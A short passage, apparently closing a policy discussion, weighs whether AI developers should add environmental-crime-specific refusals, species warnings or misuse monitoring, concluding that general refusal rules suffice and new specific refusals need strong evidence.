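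These arguments support different measures, so developers can draw on both sides. General rules are enough for refusals, since they already cover forgery and fabricated data. Specific knowledge is most useful for species warnings, which barely inconvenience honest users, and for monitoring, where an occasional search for environmental misuse would take little effort. New refusals specific to environmental crime would be harder to justify without high results from both an experiment and field evidence, except perhaps for a species so rare that a few successful poachers could wipe it out.
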